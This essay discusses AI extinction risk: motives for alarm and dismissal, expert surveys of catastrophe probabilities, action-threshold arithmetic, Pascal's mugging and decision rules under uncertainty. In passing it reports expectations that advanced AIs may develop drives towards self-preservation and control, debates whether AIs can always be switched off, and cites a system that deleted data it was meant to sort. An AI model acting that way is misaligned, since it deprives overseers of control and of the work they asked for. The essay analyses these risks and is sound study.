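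Valentine, a member of the community worried about AI who co-founded a centre in 2012 to teach people to reason better, writes that he came to realise he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he guesses that others do something similar. He suggests that some very clever people carry a pain from infancy that they cannot recognise, so they experience it as a horror in the world. In his account, they repeat the horror to one another when they meet, which feels comforting but never quite comforts them, so their alarm grows.

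Valentine also thinks there is a real concern about AI. He isn't sure that his theory describes anyone on LessWrong, and he says it might be hard to show that the theory was wrong if it were, so it can't support much. He proposes that if January 2028 feels much like 2025 but people are still announcing that doom is imminent, they should stop and reconsider. One reader replied that most people he knew who expected powerful AI soon thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037. In that case, both Valentine and the people he is diagnosing should expect a quiet 2028, so it couldn't settle which of them was right.

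Group loyalty is a more plausible explanation for AI warnings than infant trauma. Someone whose friends, employer and donors all think AI may end the world would lose a lot by deciding that it won't. But many of the same people love technology and hope that AI will cure diseases, perhaps their own, which gives them a strong reason to want the warnings to be wrong.

### Motives for dismissal

The obvious motive for dismissing AI warnings is money. In an essay promoting AI, the venture capital firm a16z called the spread of AI a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear". The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial reason to say this whether or not it is true.

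A career can have the same effect with less money involved. To take the warnings seriously, an engineer who has spent fifteen years on machine learning would have to accept that his life's work might be a mistake, and then explain to his family why he was giving up his salary. He may also have doubts but dismiss the warnings in public because his employer would object if he voiced them. In that case his dismissal isn't motivated reasoning, because he hasn't persuaded himself that the warnings are wrong.

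People with no stake in the industry can also have motives for dismissing the warnings. It is more comfortable to think that one's children will grow up in a normal world, and people sometimes avoid information that might be unpleasant, which psychologists call the ostrich effect. People may also want to protect their status. Researchers long treated talk of machines taking over as science fiction, and a young academic who raised the possibility could expect colleagues not to take it seriously.

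Some people dislike those who give the warnings. Valentine complains that people worried about AI risk refer to the rest of humanity as "normies" and "NPCs" (video game characters that no player controls). People who learn that a group talks about them this way will find it easier to believe that the group is wrong about everything else. The dislike is mutual, and people now use "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults.

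These stories are all plausible, but it would be easy to invent as many more for either side, so plausibility alone is little reason to believe them.

### Who worries?

Researchers in industry do not appear to worry less about AI than academics do, whereas we would expect them to if money were the main reason for dismissing the danger. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent in each group put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 per cent. Well-known individuals' estimates don't divide clearly by employer either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs an AI company, 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton and 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio, though people who give such estimates do not all mean the same thing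 by doom.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs in more detail. The table shows each group's average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

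| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

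People in industry were more dismissive than academics on the first and last statements and less dismissive on the other three. At most 18 people in industry answered, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The safety researchers' answers did differ clearly from the other groups', but there were only about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Even if that difference is real, it could be because worried people go into safety work or because working in safety keeps people worried.

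These results are evidence against the crude theory that an industry salary makes people dismiss the danger. They don't rule out motivated dismissal among the handful of executives and investors with fortunes at stake, who would hardly affect the median of a large survey. A questionnaire also can't detect a motive that changes only what people say in public.

### Does knowing more make people worry less?

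Hanson's account suggests that people who know more about AI should be less afraid of it. The surveys mostly point the other way:

- In Grace's survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it.
- About 40 per cent of the students in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Those who had taken a computer science class in AI agreed more often than those who had not.
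- Among Field's experts, 15 per cent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always just turn a misbehaving AI off. Among the others it was 41 per cent.

Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That would be a convenient finding for people who worry about AI, since they could answer critics by telling them to read more. But worried people are also more likely to read about AI risk in the first place, and safety researchers know the vocabulary because of their job. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject shows how strong such selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before anyone had spoken, the median answer was a 40 to 60 per cent chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment.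 The paper attributes the large gap between this and the researchers' 5 per cent partly to who chose to attend, though it also worded the question differently.

Field ran a small experiment that bears on whether ignorance causes scepticism. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. The warnings had no clear effect on anyone's beliefs. Only 87 people reached this part of the study and the passages were brief, so the experiment can't rule out that years of study would change people's views. But it leaves only correlations as evidence that ignorance causes scepticism, and they are fairly weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, accounts for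 about 5 per cent of the variation in whether experts thought the risks overstated.

Sceptics can also point to something their opponents know less about. The most worried experts in Field's survey knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did, so a sceptic could say that these experts fear AI because they don't build it.

Dread of change doesn't fit the evidence well either, because people who simply feared the new would not expect as much good from AI as researchers do. In Grace's survey, researchers who had thought more about the subject gave a median probability of 15 per cent to an "extremely good" outcome from human-level AI, compared with 10 per cent among those who had thought less. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, the largest group, about 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

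All these comparisons group people by employer or knowledge. They don't show whether anxious people worry more about AI than calm people do, or whether researchers' views change when they move from a university to an AI company. A single survey can't answer the second question, because that requires following the same researchers as they change jobs.

### A quarrel between surveys

The people who run the surveys also accuse one another. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that only 3 per cent of the thousands of AI researchers they surveyed in 2024 named existential risk as their greatest worry. About 11 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer, and 5 per cent named hype. They criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to forecast extinction, and mention that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Replying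 to critics in general, Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate her methods.

The organisation's interests are a fair reason to examine closely how it worded its questions. But O'Donovan and colleagues are also arguing for a position. They present their 3 per cent figure as a corrective to AI safety's attention to speculative dangers, and they want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public. A reader who distrusts the first survey because of its sponsors should read the second just as carefully.

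The two results are compatible because the first survey measured how likely researchers think it is that AI will end humanity, while the second measured what they worry about. A researcher can put that chance at 5 per cent and still worry most about fraud, as a motorist may worry more about being late than about a fatal crash. The 3 per cent also slightly understates how many people fear losing control of AI, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at another 4 per cent.

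### "You would say that"

Some dismissals of AI risk are surely motivated. Students will disparage a meaningless test because they did badly on it, so it would be very strange if nobody bent their judgement about AI to protect a fortune or a career. It would be just as strange if nobody exaggerated the danger for similar reasons. It is hard to tell which people have done this, because someone who studied the arguments and found them weak ends up with the same opinion as someone who couldn't bear to look at them.

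Critics often attribute a motive that would fit any behaviour. When the head of an AI company warns about AI, they say he is advertising how powerful his product is. If he reassured people instead, they would say he was protecting his sales. An accusation they would have made either way gives us no information about him.

Calling a dismissal motivated is an argument from motive too, so it does not refute the dismissal, even when the motive is proven. It also invites a similar reply. If a campaigner says that a sceptic is protecting his shares, the sceptic can answer that campaigners need a villain to raise funds. Both may be right about the other's motives, and they can trade such accusations indefinitely without discussing what an AI system can or cannot do.

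### What is left to argue about

Discounting testimony from interested parties on both sides still leaves the surveyed researchers, most of whom have no large financial stake in the answer. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so they are poor evidence of the true probability, but they are good evidence that informed people without an obvious stake disagree. This makes it hard to maintain that everyone who is worried is a fraud or that everyone who is not is a fool.

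Hanson's article also makes a serious case for calm that doesn't depend on its talk of prejudice. He expects AI to improve gradually, supervised by many competing organisations that test their systems because they would be liable for the damage. He thinks the worst failures would resemble a military coup or managers stealing from a firm's owners, and would seldom threaten the rest of the world. People who worry about AI can answer this case without mentioning his feelings about robots. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it could pay, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Hanson partly accepts this point, since he would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the company responsible.

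Field's results suggest that much of the remaining disagreement is about what future AIs will be like. Experts who think the risks are overstated also tend to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people could always switch them off. Those who want researchers to take catastrophe seriously tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Researchers can test parts of both beliefs on existing systems, and others with different hopes can repeat the tests.

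## How likely must a catastrophe be before a precaution is worth its cost?

People who agree on a 5 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could still disagree about what to do. How likely a disaster must be before a precaution makes sense depends on what the precaution costs, how well it works and how much harm it might prevent.

### The action threshold

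Let p be the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the probability, so that p falls to p(1 − r). On average, people lose pL without the precaution and p(1 − r)L with it. The precaution therefore saves prL on average, and it is worth taking if that is more than it costs:

prL > C, or p > C/(rL)

The quantity on the right, C/(rL), is the action threshold.

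In an invented example, a precaution costs $50 billion and removes a quarter of the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A quarter of $10 trillion is $2.5 trillion, and $50 billion is 2 per cent of that, so the precaution is worth taking if the catastrophe is more than 2 per cent likely. At 5 per cent, it would prevent $125 billion in losses on average.

If the precaution removed only a hundredth of the chance, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent should oppose this weak version, while someone who put it at 3 per cent should support the one that removes a quarter. So we can't tell how dangerous people think AI is from whether they support a particular law. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may still oppose a law because they think it wouldn't reduce the danger.

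A precaution can also cause harm. If careful companies stopped work on AI, for example, a careless one might take the lead. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the $50 billion precaution itself causes a loss as large as the catastrophe. One per cent of $10 trillion is $100 billion, so the precaution now costs $150 billion on average, and its threshold rises from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the precaution is no longer worth taking. The weak version would never be worth taking, because it would save only $100 billion even if the catastrophe were certain.

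If q is the chance that the precaution itself causes such a loss, the threshold becomes C/(rL) + q/r. A larger loss lowers only the first term, as the table shows.

| Size of the loss | Threshold if the precaution is harmless | Threshold if it has a 1% chance of causing an equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 2% | 6% |
| $100 trillion | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.02% | 4.02% |

The threshold for the harmless precaution falls towards zero as the catastrophe grows. The threshold for the risky precaution never falls below 4 per cent, because a larger catastrophe also makes that precaution's own failure worse.

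These thresholds apply to a choice between a precaution and doing nothing, but a cheaper precaution may also be available. If one costs $10 billion and removes a fifth of the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, with no side effects, its threshold is 0.5 per cent. The harmless $50 billion precaution costs another $40 billion and removes only another twentieth of the chance, so the extra spending makes sense only if the chance is above 8 per cent. At 5 per cent, the $50 billion precaution is better than doing nothing but worse than the $10 billion one.

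The formula also treats paying $50 billion as being as bad as a one in 200 chance of losing $10 trillion. Many people would pay more than that to avoid ruin, as they do when they buy insurance, and this would lower the threshold. L is also hard to set for human extinction, because there is no agreed price for it.

### The smoke detector principle

Animals seem to have evolved to follow a similar rule. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why people often panic, cough or vomit when they are in no danger. These responses do little harm compared with failing to respond to a real threat, so a healthy body produces many false alarms, as a good smoke detector does.

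Nesse's example is someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying put when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, r is 1 and the threshold is 100/10,000, so the person should run whenever there is at least a 1 per cent chance of a lion. When the chance is exactly 1 per cent, 99 per cent of escapes will be false alarms. Nesse gives that figure for all the escapes, but it is too high for louder noises, which are more often lions. He adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without any loss of safety.

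Some bodily alarms do serious damage. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, natural selection reduces the net harm of mistakes rather than their number, and constant anxiety worsens people's health and shortens their lives. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* describes how an immune system occasionally overreacts and injures the patient, much as the risky precaution could cause the loss it was meant to prevent. But the same article notes that drugs to calm the immune system have mostly failed in severe infections, which suggests that doctors have overestimated how often this happens. Nesse also warns against suppressing alarms too readily, since a patient who can't cough after surgery may get pneumonia.

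In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied similar reasoning to beliefs, in what they called error management theory. They argued that when one mistake does more harm than another, evolution favours minds that lean towards the less harmful one. They used this to explain why men tend to overestimate women's interest in them. A man who wrongly thinks a woman is attracted to him risks embarrassment, but if he fails to notice real interest, he may lose a chance to have children.

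We don't have to convince ourselves that AI is more dangerous than it is in order to act cautiously, because a low threshold for acting already allows for the great harm a missed warning could do. If the man listening for lions runs at a 1 per cent chance and also overestimates every chance tenfold, he will run when the real chance is 0.1 per cent, using 100 calories to avoid an average loss of 10.

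A distorted belief also affects decisions where the distortion does not help. A woman whose smoke alarm goes off should look in the kitchen. If she believed that every alarm meant a fire, she might jump out of the window when the smoke was only from burnt toast.

### Inductive risk

Scientists face a similar problem when they decide whether evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. Philosophers call the chance of getting this wrong inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision requires a value judgement, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

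Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave other people to decide what to do. A weather forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance of rain without knowing whether her listeners are planning a wedding or hoping to water a field. If she had to say simply that it would or would not rain, she would have to decide whose plans mattered more.

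Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 30 per cent is the right figure, and may be wrong about that too. Heather Douglas later illustrated the objection with studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether doubtful slides of rat liver showed tumours, and their choices affected every probability later calculated from the slides. In a passage that Price quotes, Douglas argues that society should not excuse scientists from thinking about the consequences of their errors, because "we want to hold scientists to the same standards as everyone else".

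Jeffrey's advice is still useful for judging AI. If a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent but tells a minister 20 per cent because the stakes are so high, the minister will probably allow for the stakes again when deciding what to do. But Douglas is right that some judgements come before researchers reach an estimate. Someone testing an AI model may have to decide whether an ambiguous answer was an attempt to deceive. Either choice could be wrong, so she should publish how she counted such cases to let others count them differently.

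People who report probabilities may also be the wrong people to set the threshold. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. It criticises arguments that an experiment should go ahead simply because the risk appears fairly low, without comparing the risk to a limit set beforehand. It warns that such arguments can look like public relations for a decision already made. An AI company that decides what risk is acceptable only after testing a finished product invites the same suspicion.

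### Big bang, low bar

Price's slogan "Big bang, low bar" means that the threshold for a harmless precaution falls as L grows. The 2023 *Nature* editorial he was answering concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. *Nature and the machines*, an earlier paper by Price and Matthew Connolly, had called this a serious failure of judgement because the editors had not considered the consequences of being wrong.

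Price also accuses the editors of attacking scientists' motives when they compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and said that it helped technology firms. But Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes a better argument in its passage about firms. It claims that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and adds to a real arms race in weapons. If that is right, even warning about extinction has a q above zero, because it makes a disaster more likely.

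Price should have answered this, since his low bar depends on attention being nearly harmless. However, the editors gave little evidence for their claim, and part of it looks less plausible now. They feared alarm would weaken the case for regulating AI, but two years later David Sacks complained that alarm was producing far too much regulation.

The more controversial part of Price's essay is his claim that people who dismiss a risk bear the heavier burden of proof, even if they are experts. He asks whether these experts have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

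*Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that an estimate of a very small risk should include the chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed. That chance can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. If the disaster has a one in a thousand chance when the calculation is wrong, its overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times what the expert calculated.

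The same reasoning applies to alarming arguments. Someone who has an argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but thinks there is an even chance the argument is flawed, should lower their estimate, perhaps to not much more than half. Allowing for mistakes tends to move both very high and very low estimates towards the middle.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a guide to how much risk is acceptable. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out the species. The comparison is hard to apply because AI has no obvious equivalent to a single flight. One in ten million could be the limit for each new model, for each year or for the whole of history. Airlines also reached their present safety by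 paying for improvements they could afford. If the only way to get the risk from AI below one in ten million were to give it up permanently, we would have to consider what benefits we would lose.

Using the $10 trillion catastrophe again, we can compare thresholds for three responses:

- A $10 million research programme has a one in ten chance of finding a nearly free way to remove a quarter of the risk. Its threshold is one in 25,000.
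- The harmless $50 billion precaution removes a quarter of the risk. Its threshold is 2 per cent.
- A worldwide ban costs $2 trillion and removes half of the risk. Its threshold is 40 per cent.

So Price is right that someone who wants to end all research into the danger has a lot to prove. They would have to show that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 25,000. But someone who wants the ban also has a lot to prove, since a 50% chance of catastrophe would only just justify it. Price notes that criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution for a similar reason. Anyone advocating a very costly measure should likewise have to show that it is worth the cost, however dangerous AI may be.

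### Pascal's mugging

It is easy to lower the probability needed to justify a precaution by describing a larger loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. When Pascal says he doesn't believe him, the mugger offers a larger reward.

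The trick works with threats too. A stranger might demand $100 and say that otherwise he will use magic to cause a billion billion dollars of damage. If paying would certainly stop him, anyone who thinks the threat is more likely than one in ten million billion to come true should pay. If the victim thinks it is less likely, the stranger can simply threaten more damage. Critics of AI warnings suspect a similar trick when someone multiplies a doubtful probability by the number of people who might ever be born.

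One defence is to ignore all probabilities below some limit. Most people live this way, but any limit is arbitrary, and whether we ignore a risk then depends on how we divide it up. With a limit of one in 100,000, we would worry about a one in 1,000 chance of disaster but ignore the same danger if we split it into a thousand causes, each with a one in a million chance.

A better defence is to consider what else paying might do. The stranger might be a magician who punishes people for giving in to threats. If paying is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, q equals pr, and paying is not worthwhile however large the disaster. Nobody knows that two such absurd possibilities balance exactly, but there is no reason to think one is more likely than the other. With a real danger, people can find evidence about whether a precaution would make the disaster more or less likely.

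### How small are the estimates for AI?

People who warn about AI usually reply that the objection doesn't apply to them, because the leading estimates are not tiny. AI Impacts carried out the latest large survey, the one Scott Alexander cited, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the researchers' median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 26 per cent of researchers put the probability at 25 per cent or more.

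Only 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and those who worry about extinction may have been keener to answer. The survey also probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because it drew its names from conferences where they publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about the 2023 survey, objects to the question's framing.

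Other forecasters have answered different questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute had earlier brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 dangers, using a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

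| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| The same panel, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% (median) |
| Worried experts in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
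| Sceptics in the group of 22 | The same | 0.12% |
| 272 experts, late 2025, if things go on as usual | Catastrophe such as over a million deaths or $100 billion lost, by 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 dangers |

If these estimates mean anything, which some people deny, even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is far higher than the mugger's probability. It is about one in 830, some 12,000 times the limit that Price takes from aviation. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a 0.12 per cent chance of it would justify spending up to $3 billion on a harmless precaution that cut the risk by a quarter. Ten trillion dollars is a very low figure for the end of humanity, since the world produces around ten times that in a year.

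The last row of the table shows why a probability must be paired with the loss from the event it describes. A 10 per cent chance of "catastrophe" sounds the same as the AI researchers' median, but this looser definition includes events that cost $100 billion and kill nobody. The $50 billion precaution could save at most $25 billion of that loss, so it wouldn't be worth its cost even if the event were certain. Anyone who combined the 10 per cent with the loss from human extinction would greatly exaggerate the case for action.

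Medians also don't show how much people disagree. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that among the 1,321 researchers who answered this question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from zero to 70 per cent. When Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. A person who asks several chatbots may therefore think experts agree on roughly 10 per cent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including surveys like these, so their agreement adds little evidence.

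In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. At least three quarters gave a probability above the 0.5 per cent threshold for the invented $10 billion precaution, and most gave one below the 40 per cent threshold for the ban. The commentator Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything", which is too pessimistic for someone choosing among precautions. The researchers' disagreement matters most for measures in between, such as the risky precaution with a threshold of 6 per cent.

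The surveys don't fully resolve the problem of Pascal's mugging, because they estimate the probability of a catastrophe (p) but not the share of that risk a precaution would remove (r). Suppose a charity asks for $1,000 to help prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe that has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The donation is worth making if it removes more than one billionth of that chance. Nobody can tell whether a particular donation removes one billionth of the risk, a tenth of that or nothing, and the charity can always claim that it removes enough. People who propose a precaution therefore still need to explain how it would work, even when the estimated danger is large.

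The researchers seem to set different thresholds for different measures. Portfolio reports that 72 per cent of them wanted more research into AI safety. Thirty-four per cent said a slower pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 per cent said a faster one would.

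## What should be done when no probability can be trusted?

An action threshold is no use without a probability to compare with it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is reliable enough to base policy on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how readers would react if the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years. Readers would want evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people forget to ask for it when the forecast is about AI.

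### Why the estimates may be worthless

Insurers price a driver's policy using accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city. These drivers are a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Choosing a slightly different set might change the insurer's estimate by 20 per cent, which is still close enough to set a price. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

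A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to ruin the world's harvests, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how rare the large ones should be. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests. No theory of this kind exists for AI. Researchers have tried to work out how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even if they got the

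 answer right, we would not know whether people could control such an AI.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and about a quarter of them gave answers too close to zero to show on the chart of forecasts.

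A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster can be trusted on AI risk. Someone who is good at predicting elections has not shown that she can predict alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that a serious fault may not show up in a record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, so he exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold.

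The two forecasters differ on only about one event in a hundred, and on those events the honest forecaster's advantage is around a hundredth of a point, so her average lead is about one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck's effect on the average score shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of forecasts. She therefore needs roughly ten thousand squared, or a hundred million, forecasts to be fairly sure of finishing ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The argument weakens quickly as the exaggeration gets cruder. By the same calculation, a forecaster who never went below 10 per cent would probably fall behind within about 10,000 forecasts, which a busy forecasting website could collect.

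Last, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state owes a reason to everyone who loses out when it stops people from publishing AI models. They hold that it should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they don't think a guess about extinction is enough to justify such a limit.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. Reasonable people often reject planning rules and drug laws, for example. The principle also protects only one kind of freedom. People who think AI might kill them never agreed to let a company take that risk, and they could ask for a justification too.

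Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates may be too high because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In a note, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but they leave these out because they think those who want to restrict AI must justify doing so. That may be a fair rule for a debate about coercion, but we can't use it to judge whether the estimates are too high, because anyone who checks for mistakes in only one direction will miss any in the other.

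A reader of their essay raised a different difficulty. If we were certain that a rocket would deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of impact would be about zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the rocket for that reason. Similarly, a low estimate of AI risk could mean either that AI is harmless or that people will work hard to make it safe.

### Declining to guess

A minister who rejects every probability estimate still has to decide whether companies may release their next models. If she allows the releases, she makes the same choice as someone who is confident that the danger is below the threshold.

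The economist Tyler Cowen made such a choice in March 2023. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he wrote that most living Americans had never seen truly radical technological change. According to Daily Nous (2023), he was criticising people who made broad judgements about whether AI would be good or bad. He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that people were right to go ahead with fire. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

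In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for concluding that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that uncertainty should not be reassuring.

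Cowen's defenders could say that inventions hardly ever threaten humanity, so we should assume this one won't until someone proves otherwise. Alexander answers that people have survived all of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began, but that about a dozen times a more intelligent species arose among our ancestors and wiped out the older one. The first base rate puts the risk from AI near zero and the second puts it near 100 per cent. His account of human evolution is very rough, but he uses it to show that people can trade such comparisons forever, which he calls "reference class tennis". This weakens Cowen's argument, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reference classes.

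Tokson thinks we can do better by breaking the catastrophe into steps. To judge whether AI will surpass people in general, we can look at fields where it already does, such as chess. To judge whether it would pursue the wrong goals, we can look at systems that have done so, such as one trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data instead. To judge what happens to a less capable species, we can look at animals people have driven to extinction. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an overall estimate.

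Breaking a risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities shows where people disagree, which a single number doesn't, but it can't improve the guesses that go into it. If someone can't tell whether each of three steps has a 20 or an 80 per cent chance, the product could be anything from under 1 per cent to about 51 per cent.

Alexander says that a person with no information at all about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But the answer then depends on how we word the statement. If the choice is between AI killing everyone and AI not killing everyone, each gets 50 per cent. If it is between AI killing us, ruling us, ignoring us and helping us, each gets 25. Alexander himself rejects this kind of counting when a sceptic uses it to make the danger look small. (His own estimate was 33 per cent, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot.)

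Cowen is right that it is easier to describe how everything could collapse than how millions of people would adapt, so people who argue about the future for long enough may talk themselves into despair. That is a reason to be less confident in a prediction of doom, but it doesn't make doom impossible. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* concluded more fairly that radical uncertainty about safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

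Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't claim that AI will be fine, want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. But they wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger of extinction, and one reader asked how they could know that if nobody can forecast such things.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. Under maximin, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, we work out how much worse each option would turn out than the best option in each possible situation. This shortfall is the regret, and we choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

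The rules can disagree. In the invented example below, restricting AI leads to a loss of 60 whether or not the danger is real, while proceeding leads to a loss of 100 if the danger is real and no loss if it isn't.

| | Loss if the danger is real | Loss if it is not | Worst loss | Regret if the danger is real | Regret if it is not | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
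| **Proceed** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Someone following maximin restricts, because the worst loss from restricting is 60 and the worst loss from proceeding is 100. Someone following minimax regret proceeds, because proceeding could turn out at most 40 worse than the best choice, while restricting could turn out 60 worse.

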